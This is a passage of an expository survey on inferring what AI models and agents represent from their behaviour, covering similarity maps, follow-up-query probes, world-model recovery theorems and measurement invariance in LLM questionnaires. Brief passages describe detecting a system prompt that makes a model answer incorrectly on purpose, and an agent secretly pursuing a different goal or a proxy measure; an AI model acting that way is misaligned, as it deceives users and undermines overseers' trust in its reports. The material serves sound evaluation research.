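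The map would not show whether a conversation had changed what the model represents. If a model started choosing "pain" for "knuckle" after the ten messages about the aunt, either the state or the readout might have changed, as with its answers about arthritis. Schiekiera and colleagues used a fixed set of instructions for each task, so their results don't show whether the choices and the hidden states would change together.

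### Maps from odd-one-out judgments

Psychologists also build maps from a task with only three items, in which people pick the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) introduced a way to do this for 1,854 everyday objects. Each object i gets a list of non-negative numbers, xᵢ, and the similarity of two objects is the dot product of their lists. The probability that objects i and j stay together, leaving k as the odd one out, is

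exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)].

This is the softmax function again, applied to the three similarities. A program adjusts the lists until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two closed models. ChatGPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers collected about 4.7 million judgments from each, less than half a percent of the 1.06 billion possible sets of three. With 66 numbers per object, the map predicted 56.7% of ChatGPT-3.5's new choices and 63.4% of Gemini's, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The models' answers weren't fully consistent, which limited the best achievable scores to an estimated 65.1% and 73.8%.

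These scores show that a compact map can summarise a model's choices, but not that the map matches the model's internal states. Du and colleagues checked the match in two open models, using 48 objects. The map built from each model's choices correlated with that model's internal features at .55 for Llama 3.1 and .38 for Qwen2-VL, which can process images.

Qwen2-VL's choices correlated much more closely with people's choices (.70) than with its own features. Those features correlated only .42 with the human map. A model can therefore make human-like choices while its internal similarities are much less human-like, possibly because the task draws on only some of its features. The same caution applies to *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which compares people's judgments of 128 objects with 35,000 judgments from each of 77 models.

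Changing the task can also change the map. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a map based on language-model judgments of sets of three items accounted for 80% of the variance in the corresponding human map, while one based on language-model ratings of pairs accounted for only 14%.

### The other options as context

Whether two things seem to belong together depends on the other options. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* gives the example of a tomato and milk, which someone might pair if the third item is a table but perhaps not if it is wine. This can happen without any change in the similarity between tomato and milk, because milk and wine may be more similar to each other. But the third item could also change the similarity itself by drawing attention to different features.

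Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that it does. He asked two groups of 35 people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. Both groups could choose Sweden or Hungary, and only the third option differed:

| Third option | Sweden | Hungary | Third option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Across 20 such comparisons, the choices shifted by an average of nine percentage points in the direction Tversky predicted. To explain the shift, he proposed that people sort the countries into groups and then give more weight to the features that define those groups. With Poland on the list, people tend to group it with Hungary and to group Austria with Sweden, which makes Austria and Sweden seem more alike.

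Competition between similar options could explain most of the shift in this example. Sweden's share fell by 35 points when Norway replaced Poland, but Norway received 26%, perhaps mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen Sweden. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this by repeating the experiments and also asking people to rank all the options, since Norway can take first place from Sweden without changing whether Sweden ranks above Hungary. The choices shifted again, by 4.75 percentage points on average, but there was no reliable effect on the rankings over the four studies combined. There was an effect on the rankings in one of the four, which used drawings of faces.

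In Evers and Lakens' result, choices change with the context although the underlying similarities may not. But in experiments by Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt, people judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A. Competition can't explain this pattern, because no fixed set of similarities can produce it.

The set of options also affects AI models' choices. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) describes a test in which one object has a unique shape and another a unique colour, and a model must pick the odd one out. The model favoured shape more strongly with three objects than with four or more, and the researchers found no obvious reason for the difference.

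In Schiekiera and colleagues' forced-choice prompt, the cue comes before the 16 candidates. Later tokens never alter earlier hidden states, so the candidates can't change the cue's hidden state. If the observer wants to infer that state, any effect of the candidates on the choice is a change in how the model reads it out.

The effect can be large. Suppose a model always picks the two candidates it ranks as most related to the cue. It would choose a word that ranks above 99% of the vocabulary about 99% of the time. It would choose a word that ranks above 90% only 55% of the time, depending on which other words were in the set, and a word in the middle about once in 2,000 times. Each word appears with each cue only once, so many of the table's entries depend on chance.

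Shuffling the candidates helps these accidents average out over thousands of words. The resulting map still describes choices among common nouns. If every candidate were a body part, the model could no longer pick words for "knuckle" just because they name body parts, and would have to rely on finer distinctions.

### Answers to follow-up questions

Researchers can also describe a model's state after a single question, instead of mapping a whole vocabulary. Sam and Finzi, in *Eliciting Black-Box Representations from LLMs through Self-Queries*, proposed asking the model about the answer it has just given. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, developed the method with about 50 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model thinks its answer is correct. They asked each question separately after the same answer and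 recorded the probability of "yes". A linear classifier can use the list of probabilities to predict whether the answer was right. An observer without access to the probabilities can estimate them from repeated samples with little loss of accuracy.

Each follow-up question gives a readout of the same earlier conversation in a different context, like the two readouts that together determined the state (3, 7). But nobody knows how the follow-up readouts work. Sam and colleagues found that unrelated pieces of text could also produce useful probabilities, although follow-up questions generally worked better. So a high probability of "yes" to a question about confidence need not mean that the model is confident. The researchers treat the probabilities as abstract inputs to a classifier, not as explanations.

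For Llama-3-70B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the follow-ups had an AUC of .95, compared with .71 for a linear classifier that used the model's hidden state at the last token. On a test of recognising hate speech, the follow-ups had .79 and the classifier 1.00. The model computes its replies from its internals, so the follow-ups' better results don't mean that outputs contain information missing from those internals. The classifier used only one position in the text, whereas the model can use the whole stored conversation when it replies to a follow-up.

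The probabilities can also reveal a hidden instruction. Sam and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini system prompts that told it either to be helpful or to answer questions incorrectly, and a classifier told the two apart with 93% accuracy. When they compared no system prompt with one asking for a "helpful and cautious assistant", accuracy was 54%, close to guessing. The method can therefore detect a harmful instruction without reacting to every change of wording. But a model that follows such an instruction may still represent the correct answers, and the classifier wasn't designed to detect whether it does.

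## Varying goals and environments to infer an agent's world model

An agent's actions depend on what it is trying to achieve and what it expects its actions to do, so a single action rarely reveals either. Suppose a delivery robot always takes a long corridor instead of a short one with a heavy door. It may expect the door to stay shut when it pushes, or it may earn a reward for using the long corridor. An observer who knows the robot's goal can try to infer its expectations, or vice versa, and will usually learn much more by changing the goal or the building.

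### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer knows the environment and infers the agent's goal, represented as a reward function that assigns a number to arriving in each state. The observer sees which action the agent takes in each state and looks for rewards that would make those actions the best available. Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that infinitely many reward functions fit, because the observed actions only impose a set of linear inequalities on the rewards.

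Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Adding the same amount to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes what an agent should do. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) describe the same incentives, just as Fahrenheit and Centigrade describe the same temperatures. Equal rewards everywhere also fit any behaviour, because they make every action equally good. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and no experiment can remove it. They call the remaining ambiguity experimental unidentifiability, which shrinks as the observer sees the agent in more environments.

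Suppose an observer knows that a robot likes room A least and room C most, and sets their rewards to 0 and 1. Room B is worth some unknown x in between. In a building where the robot can enter any room, it goes to C, which is consistent with any x. In a second building, the robot must choose between a door to B and a lift that goes to C half the time and to A otherwise. The lift is worth 0.5 on average, so if the robot takes the door, x is at least 0.5. A third building, where the lift reaches C 75% of the time, halves the remaining range. Ten such buildings narrow x to a range of about 0.001.

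Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the rewards as fully as theoretically possible. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

All this assumes that the agent behaves optimally in the environment as it really is. If the robot wrongly believed that the lift never reached C, it would take the door whatever B was worth, and the observer would overestimate x.

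### What counts as a competent agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes an observer who chooses an agent's goals, sees what the agent does, and works out from this how the environment responds to actions.

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability p. Richens and colleagues define a world model as any approximation of these probabilities with bounded error. A record of the robot's current location is therefore not a world model, because it doesn't predict what happens when the robot pushes a door. They also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, sees the full state and never chooses at random.

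The simplest goal in their framework is a single condition that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. The observer can build more complex goals by chaining conditions in a fixed order and offering several chains as alternatives. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest chain. Their example is a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a set sequence of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

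An agent is competent, with failure rate δ and maximum depth n, if for every goal of depth n or less

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time and δ is 0.2, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time. The definition concerns only success, so it doesn't require the agent to have consistent preferences or to plan.

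### Measuring a probability with either-or goals

Suppose the heavy door opens on 30% of pushes, and the observer wants to recover that number from the robot's choices. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Beep, then push the door on ten separate visits and get through **at most r** times.
- Flash a light, then push the door on ten separate visits and get through **more than r** times.

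The robot has to return to the door and push it ten times either way, so it can't influence the number of successes. The only decision that matters is the first one, when it commits itself to one of the alternatives by beeping or flashing. It should choose the likelier one, and the binomial distribution gives the chances:

| r | At most r successes | More than r successes | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
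| 0 | .03 | .97 | Flash |
| 1 | .15 | .85 | Flash |
| 2 | .38 | .62 | Flash |
| 3 | .65 | .35 | Beep |
| 4 | .85 | .15 | Beep |
| 5 | .95 | .05 | Beep |

An optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at r = 3. It would switch at the same point for any p between about .26 and .36, so the switch shows that p is in that range. The observer needs to see only the robot's first action, not the push on the door. As with the lift, the observer learns an unknown quantity by finding where the agent's preference changes along a known scale.

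Richens and colleagues use two slightly different estimates. Their algorithm subtracts one half from the switch point before dividing by the number of trials, which gives .25 here. Their proof of the general error bound omits the subtraction, which gives .30. The difference becomes negligible with many trials.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong place. With δ = .5, it may choose the worse alternative if that alternative succeeds at least half as often as the better one. It may then beep at r = 2, since .38 is more than half of .62, or flash at r = 3, since .35 is more than half of .65. So it can switch at 2, 3 or 4. With δ = .2, it can make neither mistake, so it must still switch at 3.

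### The error bound

The general bound follows from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of successes in m trials and r* the point where the agent switches. Competence implies that P(X ≤ r*) and P(X ≥ r*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is one half for an optimal agent and one third when δ = .5. A point with that much probability on both sides can't be far from the average, mp. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations. The standard deviation of X is √(mp(1 − p)), so dividing by m gives

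|r*/m − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

A goal with m trials has depth n = 2m + 1, because each trial involves reaching the door and pushing it, then meeting the condition on the outcome, and the first action adds one more. In terms of depth, the bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where p̂ is the estimate. For the door, with p = .3, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Trials | δ = 0 | δ = .5 | δ = .9 |
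|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 10 | .145 | .205 | .458 |
| 101 | 50 | .065 | .092 | .205 |
| 1,001 | 500 | .020 | .029 | .065 |

Even an agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible success rate reveals p to within .065, provided the guarantee holds at depth 1,001. This condition is demanding because it covers goals that take 500 visits to the door. When δ is small and the goals are deep, the error shrinks faster than in the table, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n.

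The bound is less useful for rare events. If the door opened on 1% of pushes, the estimate inferred from an optimal agent at depth 101 could be off by up to .014, more than the probability itself. Such an agent doesn't need to distinguish a door that rarely opens from one that never does.

The theorem assumes competence on every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only about n goals for each transition. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state yields the full model.

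### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Goals that the agent must meet at the next step reveal much less. Suppose the observer tells the robot to get through the door in one step, and the robot pushes the door instead of pulling it. If the robot is optimal, pushing works at least as often as pulling, but the probability of success could be .9 for pushing and .1 for pulling, or .01 for both.

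Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices don't narrow the possible values of any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal for all such goals. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so any record of choices would be compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. The either-or goals avoid this problem because repeated trials let the observer compare the unknown probability with a known count.

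### A test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure that compares an unbroken run of successes with an unbroken run of failures. For the door, an optimal robot would prefer one success (.30) to four failures in a row (.7⁴ = .24), but prefer three failures in a row (.34) to one success. Together, these choices imply that the probability of success is between .28 and .32, a narrower range than the ten-trial comparison gave. The deepest goal needed has depth 9.

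The test environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and each action could lead to at most five different states. The agents explored it at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps, built a model from what they saw and planned with that model. The procedure had access only to their choices. The researchers trained ten agents for each length of exploration and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities:

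| Steps of exploration | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 100 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | .171 | .156 | .155 |
| 2,000 | .111 | .074 | .072 |
| 10,000 | .066 | .032 | .031 |

Beyond depth 100, the error hardly falls. The remaining error is probably the agents' own. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 combinations of state and action about 100 times. An estimate of a .2 probability from 100 observations is off by about .03 on average, close to the .031 in the table. The procedure therefore seems to have recovered what the agents had learned, including their mistakes.

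All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. The procedure still worked reasonably well because their average failure rate was low. But the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure would work on an agent trained without one.

### Random choices and partial observation

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see the full state.

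An agent that chooses at random may beep 60% of the time and flash 40% of the time when given the same goal. The observer needs to know these probabilities or estimate them by asking repeatedly. The observer then looks for the value of r where beeping becomes more common than flashing. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that chose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin would achieve at least half the best success rate without knowing anything about the door.

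With m trials, the new bound is

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m,  where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For the door, with 50 trials and δ = .2, the bound is .124, compared with .072 for an agent that never chooses at random. Cifuentes considers the larger bound reasonable because an agent that randomizes between the alternatives can partly avoid learning which is better.

The result for partial observation is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the agent doesn't need to know where it is, because it can achieve these goals by wandering at random until it has pushed the door ten times. It only has to get its first choice right. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent could achieve one without realising it. If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, and everything looked the same, an agent could be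 optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. Cifuentes leaves open what an observer could recover in less extreme cases. He also notes that the result might fail if agents had to achieve their goals quickly.

He also proved that goals with only two alternatives, like the runs of successes and failures, are enough for agents that don't choose at random. With these goals, the error shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, and the number of goals needed for each transition grows only in proportion to n.

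### Competence on some goals but not others

Real agents are rarely competent at everything. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that no agent can be competent on every goal if it isn't optimal and its choices depend only on its current state and goal. The agent will exceed any failure rate below 1 that the observer allows on some sufficiently deep goal.

Lu and colleagues therefore check one transition at a time. Their observer asks the robot to choose between exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes. An optimal robot prefers r once p is at most (r + 1)/(m + 1). For the door and ten trials, it switches at r = 3, which puts p between 3/11 and 4/11. The midpoint is .318, with an error of at most .045. For agents that aren't optimal, the bound is

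|p̂ − p| ≤ 1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + (δ/(1 − 2δ)) p(1 − p).

This bound is tighter than Richens and colleagues' bound when δ is small and there are few trials, but its second term doesn't shrink with more trials. With δ = .2, that term stays at .07 for the door, while their bound eventually falls to zero.

The larger drawback is that the check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it. An auditor with a simulator can use the check to find which parts of the environment an agent has learned, but not to discover an unknown probability. In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and the agent consistently reached them by near-optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops.

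They also show why an observer can't assume that an agent is competent. If an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer looking for a model that makes sense of the agent's choices might find this false model instead.

### Whose model does the observer recover?

The theorem of Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's probabilities from the agent's policy, meaning its choices for every goal and history. The main objection, which they acknowledge, is that the theorem doesn't show how the agent stores those probabilities internally or whether it uses them to plan.

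Suppose an engineer works out the best first action for every goal and gives the robot a table of the answers. The robot looks up each goal and switches at r = 3, so the procedure returns about .3. But the table contains no probabilities, and the robot never predicts anything. When Richens and colleagues say that an agent contains a world model, they mean that its policy contains enough information to reconstruct one. As with Nerode's states, we can't use outputs to tell apart two mechanisms that always behave alike.

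The agent's beliefs may also differ from the facts. A robot might believe the door opens on 60% of pushes when the true figure is 30%. It would then switch at r = 6. At r = 5 it would choose "more than 5", which succeeds 5% of the time, although "at most 5" would succeed 95% of the time. This robot isn't competent by the theorem's definition, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee about it.

Richens and colleagues reply that an observer can recover the agent's subjective model by changing one assumption. The observer assumes that the agent's choices would be nearly optimal if its model were correct, instead of requiring them to succeed in the real environment. The mathematics is unchanged, and the procedure returns the agent's model with the same error bound. For this robot, it would return about 0.6.

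A drawback of this reply is that it assumes the agent has a model and acts consistently with it, whereas the original theorem derived the model from the agent's success, which an observer can at least try to measure. Richens and colleagues consider their assumption weaker than those of older theorems, such as Leonard Savage's, which assign beliefs and preferences to any agent that meets certain standards of rationality. They also warn that an agent may know more than its choices show. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly, the procedure may miss knowledge that a probe on the agent's activations would find.

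The readout could also cause a late switch, since a robot that correctly believes the figure is 30% might have a habit of flashing its light. The observer can check for this by swapping the signals, so that flashing means "at most r". The habit would then make the robot switch early, while a belief in 60% would still make it switch at 6. Swapping the signals wouldn't help if the robot had misunderstood the goal or was secretly pursuing another one. The procedure relies on the agent pursuing the goal it was given, just as inverse reinforcement learning relies on the agent understanding its environment.

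### Adapting to changed environments

An observer can also change the environment and keep the goal fixed, as Richens and Everitt (2024) do in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. They prove that an agent that adapts well to enough of these changes must have learned a causal model, which specifies what causes what and how strongly.

Suppose an AI system must say whether each patient has an infection, and it scores a point for each correct answer. In its training data, 40% of patients have a fever. Of these, 80% have an infection, compared with 10% of the other patients. The best policy is to answer yes for patients with a fever and no for the rest. These figures could arise if infections cause fevers or if fevers cause infections, and we can't tell from the system's ordinary answers which it has learned.

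Now suppose the system learns that every patient has taken a drug that causes fever. If infections cause fevers, the drug leaves the overall infection rate at 38%, so the system should answer no for everyone. If fevers cause infections, the drug raises the rate to 80%, so the system should answer yes.

The observer can also measure probabilities by changing the environment. In a simulated ward where infections cause fevers and everyone has taken the drug, the observer infects a randomly chosen share q of the patients. The infection rate becomes q + .38(1 − q), which passes one half when q is about .19. If the system switches from no to yes at that point, the observer can calculate that the original rate was 38%.

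In their proof, Richens and Everitt also look for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches. For almost all decision tasks of the type they consider, the optimal decisions under all mixtures of changes determine the causal relations and probabilities of all the variables that affect the agent's score, including those the agent never sees. If the agent's decisions fall slightly short of optimal, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any such change.

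The theorem requires the observer to know how the agent scores points, and the agent to cope with changes to every variable in the environment. The agent's decision also can't affect the variables that determine its score, so the theorem covers diagnosis but not treatment. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to cases like treatment. They assume that the agent knows what has changed, which makes its task easier. Whatever it needs to know in that case, it would also need to know if it had to discover the change itself.

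Changing an agent's environment can reveal facts about its world model that changing its goals cannot. Richens and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that an agent could achieve every goal in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It would need to know this to cope if someone interfered with one of them.

### What behaviour in one environment leaves open

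Observers often want to predict what an AI system will do in a new environment when they have seen it in only one. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much such observers can infer. They assume that the system chooses whatever it expects to be best according to an internal causal model, and that this model is "grounded" in the original environment, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of each decision there.

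Their main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure. There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the system nor the observer can tell them apart directly. The hospital then considers using the system for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows two internal models that the system might have:

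| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | Recovers without the drug | Recovers with the drug, model 1 | Recovers with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | Poor | B only | Neither | A only |
| 3 | Poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | Good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B only | A only |
| **Share recovering** | | **A 40%, B 60%** | **A 20%, B 80%** | **A 80%, B 40%** |

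Without the second drug, the two models make identical predictions about blood pressure and recovery. B is better under both, so the system prescribes B. With the second drug, B is still better under model 1, but A is better under model 2. The models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, whose blood pressure was already good, but differ on the other three types because nobody has seen how those patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is good.

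This also shows how an observer could mistake a change of environment for a change in the system's internal model. Suppose the system prescribes B for a year and then switches to A when patients start taking the second drug. A system with model 2 would make this switch without any change to its model. If the observer knows that the model stayed the same, the switch rules out model 1.

### When an observer can rule out a decision

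The observer can rule out a treatment if the other one would be better according to every model that fits the data. To check whether B must beat A, the observer makes the worst possible assumption about B and the best possible one about A. Let G be good blood pressure and R be recovery. At worst, the only patients who recover with B are those already seen to recover with good blood pressure. At best, everyone with poor blood pressure recovers with A once they take the drug. The observer can therefore rule out A if

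P_B(R and G) − [P_A(R and G) + 1 − P_A(G)] > 0,

where the subscripts show which treatment the patients received. Bellot and colleagues prove that this condition is exact. If it fails for both treatments, there are models that fit all the data and favour each of them.

In the example, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover with B, and half recover with A. The left-hand side is .4 − (.2 + .6) = −.4, so the observer can't rule out A. Swapping the treatments gives .2 − (.4 + .6) = −.8, so the observer can't rule out B either. These numbers are the lowest possible values of what Bellot and colleagues call the preference gap, the difference between the recovery rates the system expects from the two treatments. Without any data the gap could be as low as −1, so the observed behaviour has narrowed the range of possible gaps a little.

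The result depends on how often the original environment resembled the new one. Suppose the recovery rates among patients with good blood pressure stay the same, but a share g of all patients have good blood pressure. The condition for ruling out A becomes g − (g/2 + 1 − g) > 0, which holds when g is more than two thirds. In a hospital where 70% of patients already had good blood pressure, the observer could be sure the system wouldn't prescribe A to patients taking the second drug.

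Watching the system in several environments helps for the same reason. If the system is grounded in each environment, the observer can calculate the limits from each and use the tightest. An environment in which everyone already takes the second drug would answer the question.

Knowing exactly what will change matters just as much. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour they have recorded. The system may have its own view of the change, which could favour any treatment. Partial information may not be enough either. Suppose a group of patients is older, and 90% of them have the blood pressure recorded as good in this example, up from 40%. The limits on the preference gap are then −.55 and −1, so the observer can't exclude either treatment.

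The limits also depend on the assumptions about the system. If its predicted probabilities in the original environment are off by up to .1 in total, the limits for the second drug fall from −.4 and −.8 to −.55 and −.88. They fall to −.64 and −.82 if the system has learned to pursue its own measure of health, which registers health in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does.

An observer can learn almost nothing about some of a system's beliefs, however long they watch. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that a patient would do equally well if they belonged to a different group. Suppose 70% of patients in one group recover with a treatment. The system's model might imply that none of those patients would have recovered as members of the other group, or that all of them would have. Both possibilities fit every treatment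 and recovery the observer has seen, so the observer can't tell whether the system regards its decisions as fair.

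## Testing whether an inference holds across contexts

Bellot and colleagues' hospital example shows that an inference that is correct in one environment can be wrong in another. An observer can look for such failures by repeating the inference under changed conditions.

Suppose a model answers no to the knuckle question, and the observer infers that it represents the claim as false. The observer then rewords the question, swaps the order of the answer options and adds a paragraph about gardening at the start. These changes have nothing to do with joints, so if the inference is right, the answer should still be no. In an invariance test like this one, the observer makes changes that should not affect the represented content and checks whether the relation between content and output stays the same.

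A model that answers no to every question would pass a test that only checks whether its answer stays the same. The observer therefore also needs changes that should alter the answer, such as asking whether a torn knee ligament raises the risk of arthritis, which it does. Even then, a pass rules out only explanations that predict a difference between the conditions tested. If the model tends to agree with its users, and the user sounds doubtful in every version of the question, the answers will match and the observer won't detect the tendency.

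Failures are also hard to interpret. The system's internal state may have changed, or the way that state affects the output may have changed. The gardening paragraph, which was meant to be irrelevant, may also have been relevant, for instance if it mentioned sore hands.

### An irrelevant pronoun

In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on five open models. The models chose "he" or "she" to complete 360 sentences, such as one in which a mechanic tells a customer that he or she has finished the repair. Each sentence makes clear who the pronoun refers to, but not that person's gender. In some trials, the sentence followed another in which the mechanic told the customer that her (or his) car would be ready in the morning. The customer's gender is no evidence about the mechanic's, so the models' choice should not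 change.

Adding an earlier sentence that contained a pronoun changed the choices of all five models, which tended to repeat that pronoun's gender, especially when it was feminine. Without the extra sentence, four of the models made choices that correlated with people's ratings of how feminine each role seems, but most of those correlations disappeared when it was added. An observer who tested only single sentences would have inferred a link between stereotypes and choices without learning that one more sentence can remove it. The models may still carry the stereotypes, though, because a strong tendency to repeat the earlier pronoun's gender could hide them.

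Kumar and colleagues also used a method that allows for any shift in the probability of each answer and tests whether the answers still depend on the context. The answers did in 19% to 52% of sentence pairs, depending on the model. The researchers conclude that in these cases the bias is not stable and the model constructs it anew in each context. The outputs don't establish this, because a single internal state can produce any pattern of answers if its readout depends on context. The result also varied with the order of the pronouns in the prompt, which should not matter either. For OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, more than a quarter of the pairs showed the effect when the masculine pronoun came first, but only 3% did when the feminine one came first.

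### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a similar problem when they compare questionnaire scores between groups, such as speakers of two languages. *Position* (2025) gives the psychometrician William Meredith's definition of measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group. Replacing "group" with "context" and "trait" with "state" gives the condition that the readout does not depend on context, p(o | s, c) = p(o | s).

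The usual model of a questionnaire answer is

y = τ + λη + error,

where η is the trait. The loading λ is the amount by which the answer rises when the trait rises by one point, and the intercept τ is the expected answer when the trait is zero. Psychometricians check whether three things are equal across groups, usually in this order:

- **Structure.** The same questions reflect the same traits.
- **Loadings.** A given difference in the trait produces the same difference in the answers, so researchers can compare how strongly traits are related to one another.
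- **Intercepts.** The same level of the trait produces the same average answer. Only then can researchers compare average trait levels.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) requires equal intercepts, or an equivalent condition for rating scales, before researchers interpret a difference in average scores between people and language models.

For example, suppose a language model rates the statement "I worry about things" from 1 to 5, first in fresh conversations and then after a long chat. In fresh conversations, τ = 0, λ = 1 and η = 3, so the average answer is 3. After the chat, the average is 4. The trait (η) may have risen to 4, or it may have stayed at 3 while the intercept (τ) rose to 1, perhaps because the chat made the model more inclined to pick high numbers. In the second case, anyone who compares the two averages will conclude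 that the model has become more anxious, although only the readout has changed.

We can't tell the two explanations apart from this statement alone, just as a change in response criterion can look like a change in evidence. A statement with the opposite meaning can help. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" indicates low anxiety, so that statement's loading is −1. If its intercept is 6, its average also starts at 3.

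| | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversations | 3 | 3 |
| After the chat, if the trait rose by 1 | 4 | 2 |
| After the chat, if both intercepts rose by 1 | 4 | 4 |

This works if the preference for high numbers affects both statements equally. If the chat had led the model to answer as an anxious person would, one rating would rise and the other would fall, just as they would if the trait had changed.

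With a longer questionnaire, researchers fit the model to both groups at once. They first let the loadings and intercepts differ between groups, then force the loadings to be equal, and then the intercepts too. They accept each equality if the fit barely worsens. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of water and energy saving, allows changes of up to 0.01 in several measures of fit, including the comparative fit index, for which 1 is a perfect fit.

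*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) applies the procedure to questionnaire answers that a language model generated for simulated men and women. The index fell from .954 to .953 with equal loadings, which is acceptable under the 0.01 rule, and then to .932 with equal intercepts, which is not. A difference in average scores between the simulated men and women could therefore come from how the model answers particular questions for each gender, even if the simulated trait is the same.

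### Questionnaires given to language models

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used opposite statements to compare 56 language models with 20,993 people. The questionnaire had 300 statements about five personality traits, and each model rated every statement in a fresh conversation. The researchers added a term b for response bias, a tendency to pick high or low numbers whatever the statement means. For a trait θ on a scale from 1 to 5, a respondent's expected averages are

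θ + b for statements that indicate the trait,
6 − θ + b for statements that indicate its opposite.

Differences in the trait move the two averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. The correlation between the averages ranged from −.69 to −.82 across people, depending on the trait, and from +.61 to +.81 across language models. Under this model, the share of the variation due to bias is (1 + correlation)/2, which gives 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for language models.

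Five of the 56 models gave the same number for every statement. On a questionnaire without opposite statements, such models would look perfectly consistent. Meyer and colleagues found that this problem is general. Across 29 scales and tasks measuring personality or attitudes to risk, the models' apparent consistency fell almost in a straight line as the share of opposite items rose, with a correlation of −.95, compared with −.41 for people. Choices between lotteries were no more reliable than self-descriptions, because a model may prefer the option labelled "B" whether or not it is the risky one.

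The 81% to 90% is the share of the differences between models that bias accounts for, not the share of any one model's answer. The models' trait scores clustered near the middle of the scale. If developers train their models to behave similarly, the traits will vary little, and even a modest bias will account for most of the differences. But the bias was also larger in models than in people. Across the scales and tasks with enough opposite items, it averaged .48 for open models and .23 for proprietary ones, compared with .09 for the average person.

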